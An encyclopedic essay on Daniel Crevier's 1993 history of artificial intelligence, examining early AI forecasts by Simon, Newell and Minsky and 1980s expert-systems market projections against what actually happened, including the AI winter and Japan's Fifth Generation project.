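# Daniel Crevier's 1993 history "AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence" as a record of failed forecasts

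## The book and the founders' forecasts, 1957 to 1970

Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) is a history of the effort to build machines that do what would take intelligence in a person. It begins in the summer of 1956, when ten young scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to launch the field, and ends in the early 1990s. Later writers use it as a source for failed forecasts because Crevier reported both what the founders of AI expected and how far the work fell behind their timetable.

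Crevier, a Canadian engineer born in 1947, received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974. Five years later he founded Coreco, a company in machine vision, which extracts information from camera images. When the book came out he was also teaching at the University of Quebec's engineering school. He worked in the field but was not one of its founders. According to the publisher's description of *AI*, the people he interviewed included Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT, and Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon University. Such interviews record what people remember of their hopes thirty years later, so documents from the 1950s and 1960s are better evidence for the exact words and date of a prediction.

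The book drew reviews well outside the computing press. Igor Aleksander reviewed it in Nature in July 1993 under the heading "Ambitious intentions", and William Sims Bainbridge in Science that August under "Grand Hopes". McKevitt's review, "Daniel Crevier, AI", followed in the British Journal for the History of Science in 1997. Publishers Weekly ran a lukewarm, unsigned notice that likened the book to a sermon for believers and predicted it would appeal mostly to people who already followed the field.

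The history has two waves of optimism. In the first, from the mid-1950s to about 1970, several founders expected that within a few decades a machine would be able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. This is called human-level AI or, in some later studies, high-level machine intelligence. In the second, in the early 1980s, the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that give advice in one narrow field by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. The second wave ended in an AI winter, a period in which confidence in AI, its funding and its sales fall together. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces the phrase to a 1984 panel where the AI scientist Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent such a winter. Some historians also speak of a winter in the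 1970s, but the one that matters most for Crevier's story began in the late 1980s.

A forecast's resolution is a comparison of what it predicted with what had happened by its deadline, under a stated reading of its terms. A forecast can miss its deadline and still come true decades later, and the founders' forecasts differ a good deal in this respect.

On page 96, Crevier discusses the most extravagant of the founders' forecasts, which Life magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970. Reference works cite pages 108 and 109 of his book for three earlier forecasts, one by Simon and Newell, one by Simon alone and one by Minsky. His overall verdict, in a passage on page 144 that Muehlhauser quotes, is that older researchers came to see in the 1970s that "their schedule had been way ahead of reality."

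### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to management decisions such as production scheduling. The society's journal printed the talk early in 1958 as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving*, with a note that the content was joint work.

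The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), reprints long extracts that show how Simon reached his predictions. He first distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known, feasible method, from ill-structured ones, where the goal is vague, the material is words (as in drafting a sick-leave policy), or nobody has a workable procedure. Most executive decisions are ill-structured, and operations research had made little progress with them. Simon argued that computers could now make progress by using heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search without guaranteeing an answer.

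Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. The best documented, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved theorems in logic. Another played fair checkers, and a third designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which a competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

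Then came four predictions, each with a limit of ten years:

- A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

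The deadline was therefore November 1967. Simon added a fifth, larger expectation, with no date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Only the four dated forecasts can be strictly judged right or wrong.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1958) in the same journal, he offered mock advice to anyone who wished to be honored as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell replied in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958). They took him to be calling the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered the charges in turn.

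### Simon's twenty years

Three years later Simon made the prediction that people now quote most often, that in twenty years machines would have the capacity for "any work that a man can do". It appeared in 1960 and again in 1965 in his book *The Shape of Automation*, and the two printings have caused confusion about the deadline. The correct deadline is 1980, counting from 1960. American Heritage (2001) placed the prediction at about the time of Minsky's 1967 forecast and gave Simon's deadline as 1985. Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) correctly dates the prediction to 1960.

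Few people who quote the sentence go on to quote the next one. Simon was forecasting what jobs people would hold in twenty years, and he based the forecast on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose a machine handles ten times as many invoices in an hour as a clerk, but moves only twice as much earth as a laborer. The machine is better at both jobs, but a firm with a limited number of machines still does best to use them for invoices and have people dig.

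Simon therefore expected people to keep their greatest advantage where the surroundings are "relatively rough". He listed some manual work, operating machinery such as earth-movers, some problem-solving that follows no set program, and face-to-face services. People would do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more of the maintenance of the system that did it. His forecast for 1980 was fairly mild, with nearly everybody still employed.

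Based on the passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. That seems to go a little too far. People would keep a comparative advantage in something even if machines outdid them at everything, as in the example of the invoices and the earth. The passage therefore doesn't change the technological claim, which was plainly false in 1980, though the context does change our picture of how large a change Simon expected to follow from it.

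A letter from Simon that *The New York Review of Books* printed in May 1966 supports the same reading. The economist Robert Heilbroner had reviewed *The Shape of Automation* and feared unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon answered that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment, and that his own generation and the next would face problems of scarcity. He projected average incomes of $14,000 for 1986, $28,000 for 2006 and $112,000 for 2046. Those figures double every twenty years, or grow about 3.5 percent a year. That rate is oddly low for someone who thought machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, unless he also expected them to take it over slowly and at a cost.

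### Minsky's generation

Minsky's best-documented forecast is on page 2 of his 1967 book, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. Machines already played games, learned to play them, and handled some algebra and some ordinary language. Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He expected researchers to have "substantially solved" the problem of building an artificial intelligence by then.

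A generation is usually twenty-five or thirty years, so the forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997, around the time Crevier's book was published. It is vaguer than Simon's in other ways too. "Few compartments" allows for exceptions, and nobody has said how much of the problem would count as substantial. American Heritage joined the opening words and the last clause into a single sentence, leaving out the part about the compartments of intellect, which is the only part a reader can check.

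Minsky had been more careful in 1961, when he told an audience that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was in his early thirties and lived until 2016, so his forecast allowed more than half a century. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling the AI problem one of the hardest science had ever taken on.

A single quotation from these years can misrepresent its speaker's views. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, beside Simon and Minsky as expecting, in 1961, that within ten or fifteen years the laboratories would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". Read alone, that remark suggests he was an enthusiast. But on a panel the same year, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Shannon said that attempts to simulate thought had "met with but qualified success". In 1963 he wrote that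 machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

### The Life magazine quotation

On 20 November 1970 Life published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California that worked out its own movements from a camera image and a typed command. Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had told him, "with quiet certitude", to expect a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", which meant between 1973 and 1978. According to Darrach, Minsky said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would teach itself to the level of genius, and a few months later its powers would be beyond calculation.

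Minsky denied having said it. Crevier reports on page 96 that Minsky "vehemently" denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and that he issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, another historian of the field, also records a long written rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". The rebuttal would be the best evidence, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

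There are good reasons to distrust Darrach apart from the denial. He misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" throughout and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and laying planks over crevices. Crevier comments on the same page that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors!" Bert Raphael, one of the three men who ran the project, told McCorduck that Darrach never saw a demonstration. The laboratory was switching computers during his visit, and Raphael said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

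Part of Darrach's article is true. In his opening scene, the robot pushes a ramp to a platform, rolls up the ramp and shoves a block off the edge. *1967 – "Shakey"*, on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, documents that feat with photographs dated 7 October 1969, a year before the article. The scene of the reporter hurrying down the corridor behind the robot seems to be fiction, as does the robot's speed of four miles an hour.

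Darrach also seems to have oversimplified expert opinion. He wrote that other researchers found Minsky's timetable wishful, that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, and that all of them agreed the machine Minsky predicted would come. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, about 27 percent expected machine intelligence at the adult human level within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent later than that. Fifteen years was therefore a minority view by 1972. Darrach may have talked to the more optimistic researchers, or the field may have become less optimistic in the two years after his article.

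Minsky may still have said something close to the quotation, since he had put "within a generation" in print three years earlier. In the 1997 interview he recalled agreeing at the time with John McCarthy, another of the founders, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's endorsement of that line no further back than 1981, so Minsky's memory of what he thought in 1970 is also weak evidence. It makes sense to count the 1967 forecast against him, citing the page number, and to list "three to eight years" as a claim that a careless magazine article attributed to him and that he rejected.

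### How the forecasts resolved

No machine met any of these forecasts by its deadline. What happened afterward varies a great deal.

| Forecast | Deadline | True by the deadline? | True by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No | Yes in substance, from May 1997 |
| Computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No | Yes: arguably in 1996, clearly in 2026 |
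| Critics accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No general acceptance | Depends on which critics count |
| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs (Simon and Newell) | November 1967 | No | No |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1980 | No | No |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky) | About 1992 to 1997 | No | Arguable |
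| Machine with average human general intelligence (Life's attribution to Minsky, which he denied) | 1973 to 1978 | No | For much mental work; not for the whole list in one machine |

Chess is the clearest case. Three years after the deadline, Darrach credited the leading program, Mac Hack, only with beating "some gifted amateurs". He thought it would probably beat the masters in another four or five years, but that forecast failed too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match on 11 May 1997 (as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*), twenty-nine and a half years after the deadline.

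In an online discussion that October, Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, wanted to wait a few more years before accepting that the prediction had come true. He argued that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have gone out in the early rounds of a real championship. On the strictest reading he had a point, because Deep Blue won a match but no title. But Simon and Newell had made an exception for rules that kept computers out, and they were plainly forecasting a machine that could beat the best human player.

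Whether the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as "important". The program Simon described in 1957 had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Those theorems were already known, though one of the proofs was new and shorter. The usual early candidate for a more important theorem is the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about whether a certain short set of axioms defines Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved that it does. Good mathematicians had tried and failed to prove this. But people, not the program, had posed the question, and whether the result was important is a matter of taste.

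In May 2026, about fifty-eight years after Simon and Newell's deadline, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Erdős had posed the problem, but the model found that his expected answer was wrong, which comes close to what Simon and Newell meant by "discover and prove".

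There is no agreed test for the music forecast. David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which wrote pieces in the style of Bach and other composers from the 1980s, is a fair candidate for meeting it, though some musicians admired the results and others found them hollow. Psychology did not develop as forecast, and computer models became one branch of the subject among several. Of the broader forecasts, Simon's fails on its literal wording, since "any work" includes every trade that needs manual skill and judgment in untidy places, the jobs he expected people to keep longest. Minsky's looks better with each year after 2020, because programs now do much of the intellectual work he had in mind, but it is more than a generation overdue.

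Simon stood by his predictions. In 1997 he discussed Deep Blue's victory with a chess grandmaster and another computer scientist in Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*. A year later the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had first appeared. Simon gave the reference in their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He must have been judging the predictions' direction rather than their timing, since the ten-year deadline had passed three decades earlier.

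## Market projections for expert systems and what the market became, 1980 to 1993

By the early 1980s the most widely repeated forecasts about AI were about sales. Research and consulting firms predicted how much companies would spend, by 1990 or 1993, on expert systems and other narrow programs, whereas the field's founders had tried to predict when a machine would match a person's general abilities. The market projections give an amount and a date, so they look easier to check than Minsky's "few compartments of intellect".

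Estimates of the expert systems market depended heavily on what the firm counted. A customer might buy a finished expert system or a shell (also called a tool or generator), which is an expert system without the rules and facts that make up its knowledge base. The customer might then hire consultants to add them, and buy a Lisp machine, a costly workstation built to run the decade's main AI programming language. Many companies also paid their own staff to build systems, and that work did not appear in any company's sales.

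### Crevier's figures

Reference works cite Crevier (pp. 161–162 and 197–203), along with HP Newquist's 1994 history *The Brain Makers*, for the claim that companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars on AI by 1985, most of it on in-house departments. They also cite Crevier (pp. 209–210) for the claim that cheaper general-purpose computers replaced the half-billion-dollar Lisp machine industry in a single year.

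Both statements are paraphrases, and the first draws on two books, so the billion-dollar figure may not be Crevier's own. Both describe money that companies had already spent or earned. The well-known projections of the period come from other documents.

### What the forecasters expected

International Resource Development (IRD), a market-research firm in Connecticut, made one of the boldest market projections for AI. The magazine IEEE Computer summarized the firm's 167-page report in September 1983, and *IRD Report* (Laws, 1983) relayed the summary to an online AI discussion group. IRD expected revenue from "all AI hardware, software, and services" to grow from $70 million that year to $8 billion in ten years. It expected medicine to be among the fastest-growing uses, with widespread application in about five years. IRD also suggested that AI software might come to dominate the computer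 industry, with more and more programming done in Lisp and similar languages.

INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) gave a more modest and more detailed forecast. INPUT, which advised computer-services companies, put the market at $65 million in 1984 and $115 million in 1985, and expected it to grow 50 percent a year to $885 million by 1990. It counted software and services but left out robotics, machine vision, simple speech recognition and specialized hardware sold without software. These exclusions partly explain why its 1985 figure is about a ninth of the $1 billion that reference works give for that year.

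In January 1986, Associated Press' *A Reasonable Expectation* reported the largest forecast, an estimate by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005 and part of almost every car, home and office. The firm was forecasting demand for something it sold, since it ran an AI applications center that was working on a tornado-prediction system for NASA.

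### The $8 billion forecast, resolved

IRD's forecast was for 1993. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which Congress had required, estimated that year's world market at about $900 million, roughly a ninth of the $8 billion forecast.

IRD's forecast that the market would grow from $70 million to $8 billion in ten years implied compound growth of about 61 percent a year. The market reached $900 million instead, which works out to about 29 percent a year. That is strong growth, but it was a little under half the forecast rate, and over ten years the difference left the market at a ninth of the forecast size.

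The result also depends on what each figure counts. The Commerce Department's $900 million included systems that companies and government agencies built for themselves, whereas IRD had forecast revenue, which normally means what sellers take in.

| What counts as the 1993 market | Size | How many times too high the forecast was | Yearly growth from $70 million in 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all spending | About $900 million | 9 | 29% |
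| North America, all spending | About $600 million | 13 | 24% |
| World, vendor sales only | About $300 million | 27 | 16% |
| North America, vendor sales only | Just over $200 million | Nearly 40 | 11% |

The third row is probably the fairest comparison. It relies on the Commerce Department's rough statement that vendors had about a third of the world market. The usual comparison, with the whole $900 million, therefore makes IRD's projection look more accurate than it was.

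The main uncertainty is hardware, which IRD counted, while the Commerce Department defined AI as software. But for the forecast to be right, buyers would have had to spend about $7 billion on machines for AI in 1993. Symbolics, the leading maker of Lisp machines, had sales of only $69 million in its 1985 fiscal year, and by 1993 the market for those machines had nearly disappeared. Ordinary computers bought to run expert systems would add to the total. Sun Microsystems claimed that AI brought in about 5 percent of its revenue, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a survey in the newsletter that Paul Harmon edited. Sun's revenue was then about $2 billion a year, so the AI share would be roughly $100 million.

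IRD's forecast for medicine was no more accurate. Harmon's breakdown of expert system users at the end of the decade did not list medicine separately. Manufacturing had 34 percent, defense and other government agencies 24 percent, and finance 18 percent.

Like the chess prediction, the $8 billion forecast may have come true late. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* gives the research firm BCC's estimate of the world AI market in 2002, which was $11.9 billion. BCC probably wasn't measuring the same thing as the Commerce Department, since it included decision support systems, a broad class of business software. If it was, sales passed $8 billion less than nine years after the deadline.

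The same estimate gives a rough check on Arthur D. Little's forecast of $126 billion. BCC expected growth of 12.2 percent a year after 2002, which would make the market about $17 billion in 2005. By that measure, the forecast was between seven and eight times too high. Only the general size of the error is reliable, because the comparison tests one firm's projection against another's and Arthur D. Little may have meant to include a good deal of ordinary electronics in cars and houses.

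### INPUT's forecast against actual sales

INPUT's $885 million projection for 1990 had three parts: $455 million for expert systems applications, $230 million for generators and AI programming languages, and $200 million for natural language systems, which let people question a database in ordinary English. The text gives the applications figure as $445 million in one place, but only $455 million fits the total. Harmon's newsletter surveyed companies that sold tools for building expert systems, so its figures can be used to check only the generator part of the projection.

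Harmon estimated that American vendors earned $80.5 million from tools in 1989, or $104.7 million including consulting. INPUT had expected the market for generators and languages to grow from $20 million in 1985 by an average of 63 percent a year, which implies about $141 million in 1989. On these figures, tool sales were a little over half what INPUT's forecast implied. For 1990, Harmon projected $108.5 million, less than half of INPUT's $230 million.

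The match is loose. INPUT's line included the AI languages Lisp and Prolog, which Harmon left out of his total. Harmon also said that he asked vendors, checked notes of conversations and adjusted the results until they seemed consistent, and that he didn't believe any specific number was correct. His text and table give different figures for mid-priced tools, and the higher one would raise the 1989 total to about $87 million.

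Harmon reported that the London research firm Ovum had published figures about twice his own. By Ovum's count, tool sales in 1989 would have been around $160 million, and INPUT's forecast for that part of the market would have been slightly too low. Harmon suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licenses, which let a company install many copies for one reduced price. That seems a good reason to prefer his lower figures, though not a conclusive one.

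INPUT's total is easier to judge, because the Commerce Department's figures for 1993 cover more of the market. The department put sales of expert systems and tools by North American vendors at about $150 million that year. INPUT had forecast $685 million for expert systems applications, generators and languages in 1990. Adding everything that companies built for themselves raises the 1993 figure only to $350 million. Natural language systems came to $64 million in 1993, compared with INPUT's forecast of $200 million for 1990, even though the 1993 figure includes speech recognition and INPUT's did not. INPUT's total was therefore far too high, regardless of how accurate its figure for tools was.

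Some estimates were far too high even for the current year. Stevenson, Plath and Bush (1991), in *Using expert systems in industrial marketing*, wrote that American corporations would spend $4 billion a year on expert systems in 1990. That is more than eleven times what the Commerce Department found for all of North America in 1993, including in-house work.

Harmon's forecasts were too high even one year ahead. He expected vendors to sell 7,000 mid-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but they sold about 4,500 and about 237. He made these errors even though he talked to vendors constantly and was trying to be careful, which makes the ten-year projections look even less reliable.

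### The collapse from 1987

The makers of Lisp machines failed first. Lisp Machines Inc., which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, went bankrupt in 1987. By then, cheaper workstations from Sun and others could run Lisp well enough for most customers. In 1985, INPUT noted that a company might pay $80,000 for expert-system software and another $30,000 for a single-user workstation.

Symbolics lasted longer. According to Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988) in *Expert systems*, an extract from an Ovum report, it had been the biggest single company in AI. Its fortunes reversed dramatically in 1987 and 1988, but by early 1990 it was profitable again and focusing on software. Harmon expected the use of Lisp workstations to decline steadily over the next two or three years. Texas Instruments and Xerox left the business, and the original Symbolics came to an end in 1996.

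The software companies suffered at about the same time. Four young firms, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, had led the industry and were known as the Gang of Four. Johnson and colleagues reported that all four lost money in 1987 and 1988 and cut staff. The Pentagon's research agency was also cutting the AI work in its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it had started in 1983 partly in response to Japan.

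Teknowledge had two large industrial backers in 1985, General Motors and the machinery maker FMC, each with an 11 percent share. By 1988 it had dropped out of the market for general-purpose tools. By 1990 it had become part of Cimflex-Teknowledge, which mainly developed software to order. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later said that he had rushed into choosing Teknowledge's second chief executive, who "just wrecked the company". He was speaking at a meeting of expert-systems pioneers that the Computer History Museum recorded in 2018, in the session *Why Did Expert Systems Decline?*

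IntelliCorp began as IntelliGenetics, one of the young companies IRD picked out in 1983. Its tool, KEE, was still the best-selling Lisp product in 1989, though the market for Lisp products was shrinking. Harmon thought almost everyone agreed that KEE was the most capable expert-systems tool available. He predicted that IntelliCorp would release a version in C, a more common language, and that the company would have to shrink. Feigenbaum and a colleague said at the 2018 meeting that IntelliCorp had five chief executives in a few years.

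Brad Allen of Inference said there that the early sales had been misleading. Within a month of shipping its product, the company was taking in a million dollars a month. The buyers were early adopters, many of them spending government money to find out what the technology could do. They then decided that it was too expensive or that they would do the work themselves. Inference moved into customer relationship management software and survived long enough to go public.

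A forecaster who extrapolated from Inference's first months of sales would have predicted a growth rate similar to IRD's. INPUT also quickly became less optimistic. In 1985 it headed a page "A.I. Market Exploding", but slides from INPUT (1989) list the future direction of expert systems as "Search for a home" and describe users' plans as uncertain.

### Growth after the collapse

The market kept growing through all this. By Harmon's figures, tool sales rose about 19 percent, from $67.5 million in 1988 to $80.5 million in 1989, a year he considered bad for several vendors. The Commerce Department found that vendors' revenue for AI as a whole more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, which means it grew at least about 15 percent a year on average. In 1988, after the worst of the losses, Ovum had forecast that the expert-systems business would grow over 30 percent a year well into the 1990s,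 which would have nearly quadrupled its revenue by 1993.

So during the AI winter, particular companies and expectations collapsed while the market kept growing. Harmon went further, declaring in early 1990 that "the AI winter is over" and predicting prosperous years for the remaining vendors. That forecast also failed, at least for profits. In a Commerce Department survey, vendors as a group made money in only one of the four years from 1989 to 1992. Four publicly traded vendors outside that survey lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Only one vendor had sales above $40 million in 1993.

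In 1985, INPUT assumed that Fortune 500 companies lacked the skill to build their own expert systems. By 1993, $171 million of the $350 million that North America spent on expert systems went to systems that corporations developed internally, more than went to vendors. Across AI as a whole, in-house work by the Defense Department and a handful of large corporations accounted for almost two-thirds of the American market.

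Spending also understates what these systems were worth to their owners. In April 1986 IBM began using a program called DEFT to find faults in large disk drives during final testing. It cost about $100,000 to build and saved $12 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. A market projection would have counted at most the $100,000, and none of it if IBM's own engineers built the program.

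Banks had similar successes. In 1988 Ovum contacted 29 banks in the United States and Europe that were leaders in expert-systems work and found systems in daily use at 19. At Banque Hervet in France, one system cut the time needed to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. A sample of leading banks is weak evidence about the average bank, but the Commerce Department estimated that 70 to 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies were using AI to some degree by the early 1990s.

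Burt Grad, who chaired the 2018 meeting, pressed the pioneers on this point. He said everybody was using knowledge-based systems, "but you didn't get the money out of it". Harmon, who was also there, was less sure that demand had ever been as wide as people hoped. He said the idea that every company should have several expert systems running "hasn't panned out".

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

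Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made the most ambitious promise of the decade. In 1981 it set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer based on logical inference. The machines were meant to hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like human beings. These aims were much closer to the hopes of AI's founders than the market projections were.

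The project also helped inflate the projections. INPUT listed it first among its reasons for expecting the American market to grow. Skeptical articles had already appeared in the press, but INPUT reminded its clients that American firms had once made most televisions, video recorders and cars at home, and warned that Japan might displace them in computing too. Fear of Japanese competition also led to public funding, through Strategic Computing in the United States and the Alvey program in Britain.

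By 1991 the project had not met its main goals, and it ended in June 1992. Reference works again cite both Crevier (pages 211 and 212) and Newquist for the judgment that expectations had far exceeded what was possible. The ministry then started another ten-year program, Real World Computing, which focused on optical computing, massively parallel processing and neural systems.

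## How Crevier explained the failures, and what he forecast himself

Crevier's book came out in April 1993, ten months after the Fifth Generation project ended, so he had two waves of failed forecasts to explain. His history covers the technical obstacles that researchers underestimated and the promises they made to get funding. Some explanations that later writers take from the book came from people he interviewed, and the origin of one is muddled.

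### Why small successes misled the founders

The founders extrapolated from programs that worked on small problems. In a critical 1973 report on British AI research, which Crevier discusses on page 117, the mathematician Sir James Lighthill explained why this was a mistake. Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplied with every added step. Lighthill argued that this combinatorial explosion would make the programs too slow to solve real problems.

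Suppose a program can choose any of ten actions at each step and check a million plans a second, which would have been very fast for 1973. It can check every five-step plan in a tenth of a second. Ten-step plans take almost three hours, fifteen-step plans about 32 years, and twenty-step plans about three million years. On a computer a thousand times faster, the program could search plans only three steps longer in the same time.

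Simon's answer in 1957 had been heuristics, or rules of thumb. If a heuristic eliminates seven of the ten actions at each step, the twenty-step search takes about an hour. But a thirty-step search still takes six and a half years, and a heuristic that works for chess doesn't help with a sick-leave policy. Success on a five-step problem was therefore little evidence of success on a thirty-step one.

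Chess encouraged the same mistake. Muehlhauser suggests that some early optimism came from the idea that solving chess might be roughly equivalent to solving AI in general. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Muehlhauser also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

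The other obstacle was common sense, which Crevier thought all machines still lacked. Machine translation had run into this early, because a program can't choose between two meanings of a word unless it knows something about what the sentence describes. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the National Research Council had spent about $20 million on translation when its advisory committee reported in 1966 that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Faster computers would not have fixed the lack of common sense, because nobody knew how to give a program an ordinary adult's knowledge.

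### The cuts of the 1970s

These obstacles explain why the forecasts failed, but only part of why the money ran short. Moravec, who had been a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, gave Crevier another reason. On page 115 he describes researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been much too optimistic. They felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. On page 117 he adds that people at DARPA talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting $2-million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

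Crevier's example is speech recognition (pp. 115–116). DARPA wanted a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, and believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had promised one. Their program understood English only if the speaker used the words in a particular order. DARPA felt duped and in 1974 canceled a grant of $3 million a year.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA gave a different account on a 1984 conference panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published in 1985 as *The Dark Ages of AI*. He thought the speech program had been cut for political reasons, in favor of newer projects, and said most of the agency's AI program had survived. Ohlander had not been at DARPA at the time and was repeating what others had told him. Moravec's report of what people said inside the agency is probably hearsay too.

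A change in the law would have hurt AI even if nobody had exaggerated. In the 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing program, believed in "funding people, not projects", a phrase that Wikipedia takes from page 65 of Crevier. He let Minsky, McCarthy, Simon and Newell spend the money almost as they liked. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 then required the agency to pay for research with a direct military purpose. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, also describes a shift from funding institutions and individuals to funding specific projects, based on an interview with Patrick Winston.

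So exaggeration probably made the cuts deeper, but some cuts were likely anyway. The new rules may have caused some of the exaggeration, because researchers applying for a specific project needed to promise a particular machine by a particular date, which those Licklider trusted had little need to do.

Britain's cuts also had more than one cause. Lighthill attacked the field for failing to reach its "grandiose objectives", and afterward AI research continued at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale support did not return until the Alvey program in 1983. But Britain was in an economic crisis in 1973 and its universities had to cut something, so Lighthill's report may mainly have influenced which subject they cut.

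Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, objects that insiders and developers have written most histories of AI, usually from a narrowly American perspective, and lists Crevier's book among them. The criticism is strongest on DARPA's motives, because a researcher's memory is a poor substitute for the agency's own records. But Moravec was not protecting his colleagues, and Garvey relies on the same two passages from Crevier for his account of the cuts.

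Garvey is more useful on how expectations recovered. He argues that after AI researchers lost credibility with their promises, they turned to warning of threats. Feigenbaum praised Japan's Fifth Generation project in a keynote speech in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published a book arguing that the project could make Japan the world's dominant industrial power, although the project included no plans for commercial products. Feigenbaum later said that the book had "a huge influence" in getting the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative started.

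### XCON and the cost of upkeep

For the 1980s, Crevier's main example is XCON, also called R1, an expert system that Carnegie Mellon developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It worked out how to configure the minicomputers that customers ordered, and by one estimate it saved DEC $40 million over six years. XCON and other early successes later became too expensive to maintain, according to Wikipedia, which cites pages 204 to 208 of Crevier. Hilary Burton made the same point in a review of Crevier that the bookseller Fishpond reprints. She also repeated a joke at DEC that XCON had replaced 75 people and needed 150 to maintain it.

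DEC kept changing its products, so XCON's rules kept going out of date. A new rule could also conflict with an old one. The number of possible pairs grows from 4,950 with a hundred rules to 499,500 with a thousand. Most pairs never interact, but the maintainers have to know which ones do. XCON couldn't learn from its mistakes, so they had to make every correction by hand.

It is less clear that upkeep made XCON a bad investment, because the figures for its costs and savings are uncertain. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, an anonymous web page, puts the maintenance staff at 59 and the savings at $25 million a year. If each person cost DEC $100,000 a year, upkeep came to $5.9 million a year, well below the savings. But the estimate of $40 million in savings over six years is only $6.7 million a year, which would leave almost nothing after upkeep.

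The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because vendors were already in trouble by 1987. Upkeep helps explain why customers lost enthusiasm by the early 1990s, but it doesn't explain the first collapse.

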